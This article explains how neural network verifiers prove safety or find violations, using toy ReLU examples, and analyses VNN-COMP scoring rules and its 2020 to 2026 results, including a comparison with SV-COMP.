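# How long neural network verifiers take to find violations and to prove safety: the evidence from competitions and benchmarks

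## What a verifier is asked and how it reaches an answer

Neural network verification means trying to prove or refute a statement about how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers can test a network on examples, but even a small range of inputs contains far more points than anyone could try, so successful tests can't prove the statement for the whole range. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute it for all the inputs at once.

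The statement a verifier checks depends on what the network is used for. For an image classifier, it is usually local robustness, which means the network must give a picture the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small set amount. For ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course, a statement limits which advisories a network may give over a range of flight states.

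An *instance* is one question to a verifier, made up of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification names the allowed inputs and the outputs that would count as a violation. Verifiers read it from a file in a common format, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the latest version of the format. A simple file gives a lower and an upper limit for every input and one condition on the outputs, for instance that the first output is no larger than the second. In competition files, that condition describes the violation. To check that a classifier prefers class 0 to class 1 everywhere in a region, the user writes the opposite condition, and the verifier searches for an input that satisfies it.

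Because the condition describes a violation of the rule, an instance is satisfiable, or *sat*, if some allowed input meets the condition. The verifier returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. If no allowed input meets the condition, the instance is unsatisfiable, or *unsat*, and the rule holds throughout the region. The instance is *undecided* if the run ends with neither answer because the time ran out, the program crashed or it returned "unknown". An undecided instance is still either sat or unsat, and a longer time limit or a better tool might show which.

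So sat means unsafe, although the word sounds like good news. Specialists get this wrong too. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) correctly defines sat as the existence of an adversarial example that violates the safety property, but adds in the same sentence that this "is referred to as safe".

The word "verified" can also mislead, because it has two meanings in the 2026 results of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the main body of evidence. VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with settings that each tool's developers choose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) has an overall table headed "Num Instances Verified", which lists 3,164 instances for the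 winning tool, α,β-CROWN. That total combines 1,982 unsat answers, which are proofs of safety, with 1,182 sat answers, which are violations. The report also has a table for each *benchmark*, a set of related instances from one proposer, and there the "Verified" column counts only unsat answers. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN has 139 instances under "Verified" and 47 under "Falsified", which together account for all 186.

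### A network small enough to work by hand

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −2 to 2. The hidden units compute

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0),

and the output is y = −a − b.

Suppose y must stay above −3. The input (2, 2) gives x₁ + x₂ = 4, so a = 4, b = 0 and y = −4. This violates the requirement, so the instance is sat, and the input (2, 2) is enough to prove it.

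Bunel and colleagues set out to prove a weaker rule, y > −5. No input breaks it, but testing inputs can't prove that. A proof needs a guaranteed lower limit on y, and the method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a lies between 0 and 4, and b has the same range. The output −a − b therefore lies between −8 and 0. Since −8 is below −5, the calculation neither proves nor disproves the rule.

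The limit of −8 is true but far too loose. The network could output −8 only if a and b were both 4, which would require x₁ + x₂ to equal both 4 and −4. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats a and b as independent.

Splitting one ReLU restores the connection between a and b. The verifier handles two cases separately, one where the input to a, x₁ + x₂, is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. In the first case, the input to b is −(x₁ + x₂), which is never positive, so b is zero. In the second, a is zero and only b can vary.

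| Case | Range of a | Range of b | Guaranteed range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −8 to 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | −4 to 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 | −4 to 0 |

Every allowed input falls under one of the two cases, and in both of them y stays above −5. The instance is unsat.

### The usual order of work

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the order that α,β-CROWN typically follows on control problems. The verifier first looks for a violation, then tries to prove safety with bounds that are quick to compute, and starts the slow search by splitting only if both fail. Most of the competition's tools follow a similar order.

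The opening search is an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from one or more points in the allowed region and measures how far the output at each is from a violation. It then moves each point in the direction that shrinks this margin fastest, and pulls it back to the edge if a step leaves the region. On the toy network with the rule y > −3, a start at (0.5, 0.2) gives y = −0.7. A step of 1 in each coordinate leads to (1.5, 1.2), where y = −2.7. The next step would land on (2.5, 2.2), outside the box, so the method pulls the point back to (2, 2), where y = −4. This violates the rule, so the search stops. Under the rule y > −5, the same steps end at the same corner with a margin of 1, which shows only that this attack failed.

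Verifiers put very different amounts of effort into the attack. Li and colleagues start PGD from a large batch of points, while the verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) takes ten steps from a single random one. In the competition, NNV tries a fixed number of simulated inputs before attempting a proof, and Agate runs its attack and its proof search in parallel. SobolBox samples the allowed region, refines the promising parts with global and then local optimisation, and reports unsat if the output range it estimates excludes a violation. Its author describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because an estimate from sampled points can miss a violation.

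If the attack finds nothing, the verifier computes bounds without any splitting. Intervals are the crudest bounds. Most current tools use linear bounds, which keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Take a ReLU whose input z may lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), and never falls below the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier replaces every such ReLU with its two lines and works backwards from the output to get a guaranteed limit on y as a linear function of the inputs. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient calculation.

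On the toy network this already does the job that intervals could not. Write s for x₁ + x₂. Then a is at most (s + 4)/2 and b is at most (4 − s)/2. The two s terms cancel in the sum, a + b is at most 4, and y is at least −4 with no split at all. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this limit, evidently a slip, since y does reach −4 at the corner.)

The slope α is a free parameter, and its value can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the rule were y < 1, which is true because y never exceeds 0. The lower lines give a ≥ α₁s and b ≥ −α₂s, so y is at most (α₂ − α₁)s. This upper bound is 4 when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, so the proof fails, but it is 0 when the slopes are equal, so the proof succeeds. Optimised bounds use the same calculation with the slopes tuned by gradient steps, a method called α-CROWN. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, runs PGD, plain linear bounds and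 optimised bounds in that order, and returns "unknown" if all three fail.

Instances that are still unsolved go to *branch and bound*, the systematic version of the split in the toy example. The verifier divides the instance into cases, computes bounds for each, discards every case whose bounds prove the rule, and divides the others again. It can divide on the sign of a ReLU's input, as above, or cut the box of allowed inputs into smaller boxes. Either way the bounds tighten, because the straight lines fit the true function more closely in a smaller case. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of such boxes at once on a graphics processor. The tool also searches again for a violation inside each box, since a counterexample that the opening attack missed may be easier to find in a smaller space.

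For ReLU networks this procedure is complete, meaning that it settles every instance given unlimited time, because the network is a linear function once the sign of every ReLU's input is known. In practice the time limit determines which instances end up undecided, so a count of undecided instances means little without it. These limits vary widely. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* allows 60 or 300 seconds per query, depending on the benchmark. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) allows 600 seconds, while the earlier set-up it builds on allowed 1,800. On ACAS Xu the competition stops a tool after 116 seconds.

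### Why a violation can end the search early

A verifier can answer sat once it finds one input that breaks the rule, but to answer unsat it must prove that no case contains such an input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network whose output should be at least −2.5. The bounding method returns a positive number when it proves the rule and a negative number when it does not. For the whole instance it returns −2.1 and proposes an input as a violation, but running the network on that input shows a false alarm. Two rounds of splitting leave four cases. Two of them score 0.4, so they are proved. The third scores −0.3 and gives another false alarm. The fourth scores −1.4 and contains a real counterexample, so the verifier stops and answers sat without resolving the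 third case. If the rule had been true, the verifier would have had to go back and split the third case until every part of it was proved.

Proving part of the input region safe does not show that the whole instance is safe. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives the example of a network with output y = −max(2x₁, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), where x₁ runs from −1 to 1, x₂ runs from 0 to 1, and a violation is any output of −0.5 or less. If the verifier splits on the first ReLU, it can prove the half with x₁ ≤ 0 safe in one step, because both ReLUs give zero there and so y = 0. The instance is still sat, because the point (0.3, 0.7) in the other half gives y = −0.6.

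A ReLU is undecided if its input could still be positive or negative after the verifier computes its first bounds. Each split on an undecided ReLU turns one case into two, so a proof with k undecided ReLUs may have to close up to 2ᵏ cases. That is 1,024 cases for ten undecided ReLUs and more than a million for twenty. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in total, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

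In practice, proofs need far fewer cases than the maximum. Otherwise verifiers could not return unsat answers on ACAS Xu. One split often settles several ReLUs. The toy network of Bunel and colleagues has two undecided ReLUs, a and b, and so up to four cases, but fixing the sign for a also fixed it for b, so two cases were enough. The number of cases also depends on which ReLU is split first. In the network of Swisa and Katz, starting with the second ReLU leaves the first undecided wherever x₁ is smaller than x₂, and that region needs another split.

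The ceiling of 2ᵏ cases also applies to sat instances, since the only counterexample may be in the last case the verifier opens. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. On a sat instance, however, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, and it can improve its chance of finishing early by first opening the cases that seem most likely to contain one. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, ranks the open cases by how deeply the verifier has already split them and how far their bounds fall short of a proof, then works on the highest-ranked cases first. On an unsat instance, the ranking changes only the order in which Oliva visits the cases, because it still has to close them all.

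## How the competition scores and reports each outcome

VNN-COMP gives the same number of points for a proof of safety as for a violation, although only the proof has to cover every case. In 2026 a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for an undecided instance, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the tool with the most points got a score of 100 and every other tool got its points as a percentage of that tool's total. The final ranking uses the sum of these scores. In the main track, which has 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,278.6.

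Each benchmark is worth 100 points whatever its size, so one answer counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. One answer adds about 0.09 to a tool's final score on safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances on small text classifiers, and 8.3 on cersyve, which has 12 instances on safety certificates for control systems. The scale depends on the best tool's result rather than the number of instances, so instances that no tool solves do not affect the ranking. On the traffic-sign benchmark, for example, no tool proved any instance safe, and α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding violations in 36 of the 45 instances and leaving the other 9 undecided.

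Penalties can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers on the safeNLP benchmark but lost 12,900 points to 86 penalties. A negative total counts as zero, so it scored zero on that benchmark.

### What changed between 2020 and 2026

The first competition, in 2020, awarded no points. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a friendly event without a winner. The teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so their times were not comparable.

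The competition began awarding points in 2021, and at first it gave fewer for violations that were easy to find. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that a proof earned 10 points, while a violation earned 10 only if random tests and a simple attack had failed to find it, and 1 otherwise. The fastest tool on each solved instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. The organisers counted every time under one second as one second and ignored differences of less than 0.2 seconds, so several tools could receive the larger bonus on the same instance.

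*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists 10 points for every correct violation, easy or hard. The competition still gave a time bonus that year. It dropped the bonus in 2023 and raised the penalty from 100 points to 150, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). The reports on the next two competitions repeat the remark that there was no bonus "as opposed to previous years", which makes the change look more recent than it is.

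| Year | Correct proof | Correct violation | Wrong answer | Time bonus | What settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if a simple attack finds it | −100 | 2 and 1 | Majority vote |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | −100 | 2 and 1 | A valid counterexample |
| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | 10 | −150 | None | A valid counterexample |

The one-point rule would make a large difference today. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, proved nothing on the 2026 CIFAR-100 benchmark of image classifiers, but its PGD attack found 33 violations, as many as α,β-CROWN. It earned 330 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,600, a score of 20.6. Under the 2021 rule, if the organisers' own simple attack found the same 33 violations, SuperSimple would get 33 points to α,β-CROWN's 1,303, a score of 2.5. Points awarded since 2022 therefore indicate little about how difficult a result was to obtain. Since 2023 they have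 not depended on speed either, as long as the answer arrives within the time limit.

### Who has to show evidence

The organisers usually do not know the right answer to an instance, so they need a rule for when tools disagree. In 2021 they took a majority vote, and the choice of voting scheme helped decide whether ERAN or OVAL came third. A majority vote can penalise a correct tool, for example when one verifier finds a rare counterexample and three others wrongly report that the instance is safe.

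Since 2022 the burden of proof has been on the tool that answers sat. It must hand over an input, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the input breaks the rule, the instance is sat no matter how many tools answered unsat, and all of those tools take the penalty. If it does not, the tool that supplied it takes the penalty. An unsat answer comes with no evidence, and it costs points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. (The organisers name proofs of unsat answers as a long-term goal.)

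The competition scores sat answers strictly, as Agate's results show. Agate took 955 penalties in 2026, more than all the other tools combined, and finished with a score of zero. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. On safeNLP, the two leading tools each found 662 violations and Agate took 661 penalties, so it had probably recognised nearly all of the violated instances but submitted invalid counterexamples for them.

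On the unsat side, a tool can profit from an answer it has not proved. Suppose a verifier runs out of ideas on an instance and answers unsat anyway. Let q be the probability that the answer is wrong, and c the probability that some other tool then finds a valid counterexample. The verifier loses 150 points with probability qc and gains 10 otherwise, so its expected score is

10(1 − qc) − 150qc = 10 − 160qc.

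Answering "unknown" scores 0, so an unproved answer scores better on average whenever qc is below 1/16, or 6.25%. Under the old 100-point penalty, ignoring the time bonus, the threshold was 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the 2023 increase in the penalty made unproved answers somewhat less attractive.

How much protection this gives depends almost entirely on c, the chance that rivals expose a wrong answer. If c were 1, a verifier would need to be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain points on average. If c were 0.1, an answer with a 60% chance of being wrong would still gain points on average, and if c is below 1/16, so does an answer that is certainly wrong. This chance is small on instances where attacks rarely find the counterexamples, and verifiers are also likely to get stuck on these instances. This matters even when a tool isn't guessing, because wrong answers caused by a bug that makes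 its bounds too tight earn points by the same formula.

SobolBox comes close to testing the scoring formula because its unsat answers are estimates, not proofs. In 2026 it earned 2,040 points for 204 such answers and lost 300 points to two penalties in the whole main track. Both penalties fell on a benchmark with only 21 instances and reduced its score there to zero.

### ACT on the vision transformers

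The 2026 ViT benchmark has 200 instances on two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Each instance tests local robustness to pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the full range. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. No tool produced a counterexample for any instance, so ACT received the full 2,000 points and a score of 100, while α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 for its 123 proofs.

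ACT's answers may all be right. Another tool's results match at least 123 of them, and the proposers had already removed the images for which a strong PGD attack found a violation, so most of the remaining instances are probably unsat. ACT also proved 90 instances, more than NeuralSAT or PyRAT, on the ReluSplitter benchmark, whose proposers altered networks to make verification harder.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also received ten penalties in the main track, seven of them on a 72-instance benchmark on shifts in the input data. The other tools found eight violations there, and ACT found one valid violation. The tables don't show whether ACT answered unsat on the seven penalized instances or submitted counterexamples that failed the check.

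In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of Marabou, which took second place that year, was unsound on the ViT networks. Marabou passed the problem to a commercial optimisation program, which Brix and colleagues note could report that no solution existed on instances where counterexamples were expected. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) does not list ViT among the benchmarks that Marabou entered the following year.

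None of this shows that any of ACT's 200 answers is wrong, and the 2026 results can't settle whether any are. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound tools because it has so few instances with known violations. In the formula, c is close to zero here, whatever the value of q. Five valid counterexamples would have reduced ACT's total to 1,200 points, below α,β-CROWN's 1,230.

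Without ACT's entry on ViT, α,β-CROWN would score 100 on that benchmark and 2,382.5 overall, and ACT's overall score would drop from 650.3 to 550.3, but no tool would change places. The entry has a larger effect on the number of proofs, since it accounts for 200 of ACT's 799 unsat answers in the main track.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Even the single run that checks a counterexample can go wrong, because computers store numbers with limited precision and two machines can round the same sum differently. An input that barely breaks the rule on the graphics processor where a verifier found it may satisfy the rule on the processor that checks it.

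The first version of this problem arose in 2023, when tools were supposed to submit both the input and the network's output. Some outputs were missing or differed from what the reference program, ONNX Runtime, computed, so the organisers discarded the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

In the 2025 competition, some inputs were valid counterexamples on one piece of hardware and not on another, as Wu (2025) explained to participants on behalf of the organisers in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The organisers therefore calculated the results twice, once with no tolerance in the check and once with a small tolerance. Only the fifth and sixth places changed. NNV and nnenum swapped, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

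A tolerance has its own drawback, because it changes the problem being checked. In the toy network from the previous section, the lowest output over the allowed box is −4, at the corner (2, 2). Suppose the specification counts any output of −4.00005 or less as a violation. No allowed input produces an output that low, so the instance is unsat. But if the check accepts inputs slightly outside the box, the point (2.0001, 2.0001) counts as a counterexample, with an output of −4.0002. One verifier could then prove the rule while another refuted it, and both would be correct.

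For 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs, so submitting the point (2.0001, 2.0001) would now incur a penalty, but they kept a tolerance of 0.0001 on outputs. An input that lies inside the box and misses the violation by less than this amount gets the label CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. The corner (2, 2) is such an input, since its output of −4 misses the limit by 0.00005. The tool that submits it receives the full 10 points, but its counterexample does not count against tools that answered unsat, which also receive 10 points.

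This seems to have happened at least once in 2026. The extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for, includes an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 34 of them, Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported violations on 17, and none of the three tools received a penalty. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, both a proof and a violation must have scored as correct on at least one instance. Under the published rules, that can happen only if the counterexample passed because of the tolerance.

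Ladner and colleagues call the new check a compromise. They fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and ran it on the processor of the machine type each team had chosen, which makes the verdicts reproducible. But the reference output is rounded, so another implementation could still give a different verdict on an input extremely close to the boundary.

Rounding errors can also make proofs wrong, and the competition has no check for this. Most verifiers calculate their bounds with ordinary rounded arithmetic, so a bound that only just proves a rule could be slightly too optimistic. In 2021 one of the twelve entrants, ERAN, used arithmetic that guards against rounding errors almost throughout, which Bak and colleagues say takes up to 64 times as long as unguarded 32-bit arithmetic. A tool can lose 150 points for a rounding error in a counterexample, but it is penalised for one in a proof only if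 a rival finds a violating input.

### What a dash leaves out

The 2026 results include a table with a row for every instance and a column for every tool. Each cell shows the time in seconds if the tool solved the instance, a red cross if it took a penalty, and a dash if neither happened. On one violated ACAS Xu instance, seven tools found a counterexample, in times from 0.35 seconds for Bright to 76.1 seconds for ACT. Four other tools have a dash, and nnenum and Agate have a cross.

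The table shows the same dash whether a tool stopped early, ran out of time or crashed. SuperSimple stops once its few quick methods have failed, while NNV on most networks keeps refining its analysis until the time limit. From the table alone, a reader can't tell whether a tool stopped after three seconds or was still running after 116, and an average of the listed times leaves out all the time that tools spent without reaching an answer.

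A cross can also mark either a false proof of safety or a reported violation with faulty evidence. The organisers' summary of penalties counts both under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Agate's 955 crosses are probably almost all for faulty evidence. The number of penalties is therefore a poor measure of how often verifiers call an unsafe network safe.

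The tables for single benchmarks have no column for undecided instances. Each row gives a tool's proofs, violations, penalties and the percentage of instances it solved, so readers have to calculate how many it left undecided. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of 200 instances, which leaves 40 undecided, and the table doesn't show how many of those are safe. The tables also omit any tool that timed out on every instance of a benchmark, so readers can't distinguish it from a tool that didn't take part. NeuralSAT entered all 24 benchmarks in the main track, but it has no row for traffic signs or for the benchmark on the stability of a drone controller, and the organisers list it as having 22 benchmarks.

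### How software verification weighs the two answers

VNN-COMP's equal treatment of proofs and violations is a choice, and the largest competition for verifying ordinary programs has made a different one. SV-COMP tests tools that check C and Java code for errors such as invalid memory access. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the values, which have stood since 2021:

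| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program satisfies the rule (a proof) | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the rule | +1 | −16 |

SV-COMP 2026 awards twice as many points for a proof as for a violation, and it deducts twice as many for a false proof as for a false alarm. It also has a category that counts only reports of violations and a new one that counts only proofs.

The bigger difference is how the organisers establish the truth. Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected answer, so a wrong proof loses points whether or not a rival refutes it. In the terms used above, c is always 1. An unproved claim of correctness has an expected score of 2 − 34q, which is positive only when q is below 1/17. This threshold applies to the chance of being wrong, whereas VNN-COMP's similar threshold of 1/16 applies to the much smaller chance of being wrong and found out.

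In many SV-COMP categories, a correct answer earns points only if a separate program, the validator, confirms it with the help of a witness, a file that the tool must supply with its answer. Validators have 1.5 minutes of processor time to confirm a violation and 5 minutes to confirm a proof. SV-COMP requires no witnesses for proofs about memory safety or programs with arrays, for which validators are still lacking.

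VNN-COMP could copy part of this. A few of its benchmarks are built so that the answers are known, and the organisers say they will explore using those answers as the ground truth. But for most trained networks, nobody knows the answer in advance.

The weights given to proofs and violations can change the order of the tools. In the 2026 main track, PyRAT solved 2,679 instances, including 1,586 proofs, and NeuralSAT solved 2,637, including 1,639 proofs. At 10 points per correct answer, PyRAT leads by 420 points before penalties and scaling. With 2 points for a proof and 1 for a violation, NeuralSAT would lead by 4,276 to 4,265, but its 94 penalties would put it behind again under either competition's rules.

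## How many violations and proofs the competition tools find

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, finding 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. It answered one instance wrongly and left 208 undecided.

These totals can't show whether violations or safety proofs are harder to find, because they depend on which instances the proposers submitted. Even if all 209 remaining instances were violated, the track would contain only 1,391 violated instances against 1,982 safe ones. The share of each kind that a weaker tool can also solve is a better measure of difficulty.

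### Where the missing answers are

α,β-CROWN left 77 instances undecided on ViT, 40 on CIFAR-100, 28 on CORA (small image classifiers proposed by the team behind the tool of that name), 23 on TinyImageNet, 22 on the certified-training benchmark, 9 on traffic signs and 6 on YOLO, whose network detects objects in a picture. It missed one more on each of four other benchmarks. One of these four misses is the wrong answer, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

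The first seven benchmarks test networks that recognise images. α,β-CROWN solved 79% of the 957 instances in these benchmarks and failed on four of the 2,416 instances in the other 17.

Network size explains little of this. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances undecided for the two ViT networks, which have about 70,000 parameters each. It solved all 18 instances for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the track. The results also depend on how instances are selected. For the certified-training benchmark, which uses classifiers trained to be provably robust, the proposer chose 18 of the 60 instances from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

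Another tool solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only two benchmarks. Vibecheck found 39 violations on TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN found 38, and ACT answered unsat on all 200 ViT instances. Tools may also have solved different instances within a benchmark, so the number that no tool solved is probably a little lower than the 209 that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

Ten of the other twelve tools came closer to α,β-CROWN on violations than on proofs. The exceptions were Vibecheck, which reached 98% of α,β-CROWN's count on both, and Agate, which got no credit for violations because its counterexamples were faulty. Across all 13 tools, the median was 84% of α,β-CROWN's count for violations and 44% for proofs (unsat answers).

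Part of this pattern comes from the safeNLP benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 662 of its 1,182 violations. Without safeNLP, ACT and nnenum also do relatively better on proofs, and the number of tools that fit the pattern drops from ten to eight.

### What a deliberately simple tool can do

SuperSimple is the best tool to compare the others against because it never splits an instance into cases, which is the slow part of verification. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline, partly to learn how many competition instances can be solved with simple techniques on modest hardware. It computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN also builds on.

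SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, which is 85% and 27% of α,β-CROWN's counts. It found more violations than NNV (963) and CORA (898), two full verifiers that ranked well above it.

The 85% is high largely because SuperSimple found all 662 violations in safeNLP. Without that benchmark, it found 345 violations, 66% of α,β-CROWN's 520, and 383 proofs, 24% of α,β-CROWN's 1,564. The gap between its shares of violations and proofs is smaller without safeNLP but still large.

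The table compares the tools on eight benchmarks, using the counts of Ladner and colleagues. The undecided figures are the instances left over.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN sat | α,β-CROWN unsat | α,β-CROWN undecided | SuperSimple sat | SuperSimple unsat | SuperSimple undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 0 | 662 | 161 | 257 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 127 | 40 | 33 | 0 | 167 |
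| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 139 | 0 | 38 | 54 | 94 |
| CORA | 180 | 127 | 25 | 28 | 126 | 21 | 33 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 29 | 121 | 0 | 29 | 120 | 1 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 24 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 28 | 68 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The gap is widest on CIFAR-100. The proposers had removed every instance that plain linear bounds could prove, so a tool that relies on such bounds had little chance of proving any instance safe.

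By contrast, on MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so proofs there need almost no splitting. Kaulen suggests that a benchmark this simple method nearly solves is of limited use for measuring further progress.

SuperSimple's totals are lower limits on what simple methods can do. It solved nothing on eight of the 24 benchmarks: cGAN, Collins RUL, LSNC-ReLU, MetaRoom, TLLVerifyBench, traffic signs, VGGNet16 and ViT. Some of these are not hard. On Collins RUL, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, seven tools solved all 62 instances. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises, found 43 of the 47 violations that α,β-CROWN found on cGAN, Collins RUL, MetaRoom and TLLVerifyBench. SuperSimple probably failed on these four for a technical reason, such as a layer it can't process. It also ran without a graphics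 processor, while α,β-CROWN had one.

On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved something, it found 93% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and 34% as many proofs. It found 80 fewer violations, and 61 of those 80 were on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, two synthetic benchmarks that test whether verifiers give correct answers. Another nine were on ACAS Xu and six on ml4acopf, a power grid benchmark whose proposers had checked that a simple PGD attack fails on it. SuperSimple also took 14 penalties on SAT ReLU.

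Excluding the two synthetic benchmarks, SuperSimple found 973 violations and α,β-CROWN found 992, so SuperSimple found 98% as many. Excluding safeNLP as well, the counts are 311 and 330, or 94%. On the same 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple found about a third as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. Splitting, better bounds and faster hardware therefore account for very few of the violations α,β-CROWN found on these benchmarks, but about two thirds of its proofs.

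This comparison omits instances whose violations are so rare that neither PGD nor α,β-CROWN's longer search finds one. SuperSimple's 98% is a share of the violations that α,β-CROWN found, so the share of all existing violations could be lower.

### Benchmarks and tools that break the pattern

Almost every tool had difficulty finding violations on the traffic-sign benchmark. Its three networks recognise German road signs and are binarised, meaning that nearly all their weights are +1 or −1. Instead of ReLUs, they use the sign function, which outputs +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. The proposers took three test pictures per network and let each pixel change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units, giving 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

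Besides α,β-CROWN's 36 violations, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT 1. The other ten tools solved nothing, and nobody had a proof.

The sign function helps to explain both results. PGD follows the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, but the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. A tiny change to a pixel therefore usually has no effect on the output, and plain PGD has no direction to follow unless the tool substitutes a smoother function. The jump also makes proofs harder, because when a unit's input could have either sign, straight-line bounds allow any output from −1 to +1, and this slack builds up from layer to layer.

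Most of the nine instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided probably allow only small pixel changes, because a counterexample within 3 units is also a counterexample within 5, 10 and 15. It is not known whether any of the nine is safe. α,β-CROWN found violations in all 45 instances of this benchmark in 2024, and Kaulen and colleagues report that it found them in 43 in 2025. The three years may not have tested the same pictures, because the proposers choose them at random.

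On VGGNet16, by contrast, all of the answers are proofs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The specifications allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Changing a few pixels leaves most ReLUs with a fixed sign, however large the network is, so the verifier may have little to split. NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, has no violations either. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its instances, and SuperSimple proved 26.

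Individual tools can also be better at finding proofs than violations. On the CORA benchmark, nnenum proved 21 instances, close to α,β-CROWN's 25, but found one violation while α,β-CROWN found 127. Its developers describe computing the set of outputs a network can reach and mention no separate attack. The tool CORA proved all 45 safe instances on Collins RUL but found none of the 17 violations. That looks more like a fault than a weakness of the method, because in 2025 the tool found all 23 violations on the same benchmark.

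The smaller extended track has a different mix of violations and proofs from the main track. α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances in the extended track, and 154 of them were violations. Three of the track's six benchmarks contain only violated instances: one on the monotonic behaviour of ACAS Xu (50 instances), Smart Turn Multimodal (50) and the Collins Aerospace benchmark (six).

### Totals from 2023 to 2026

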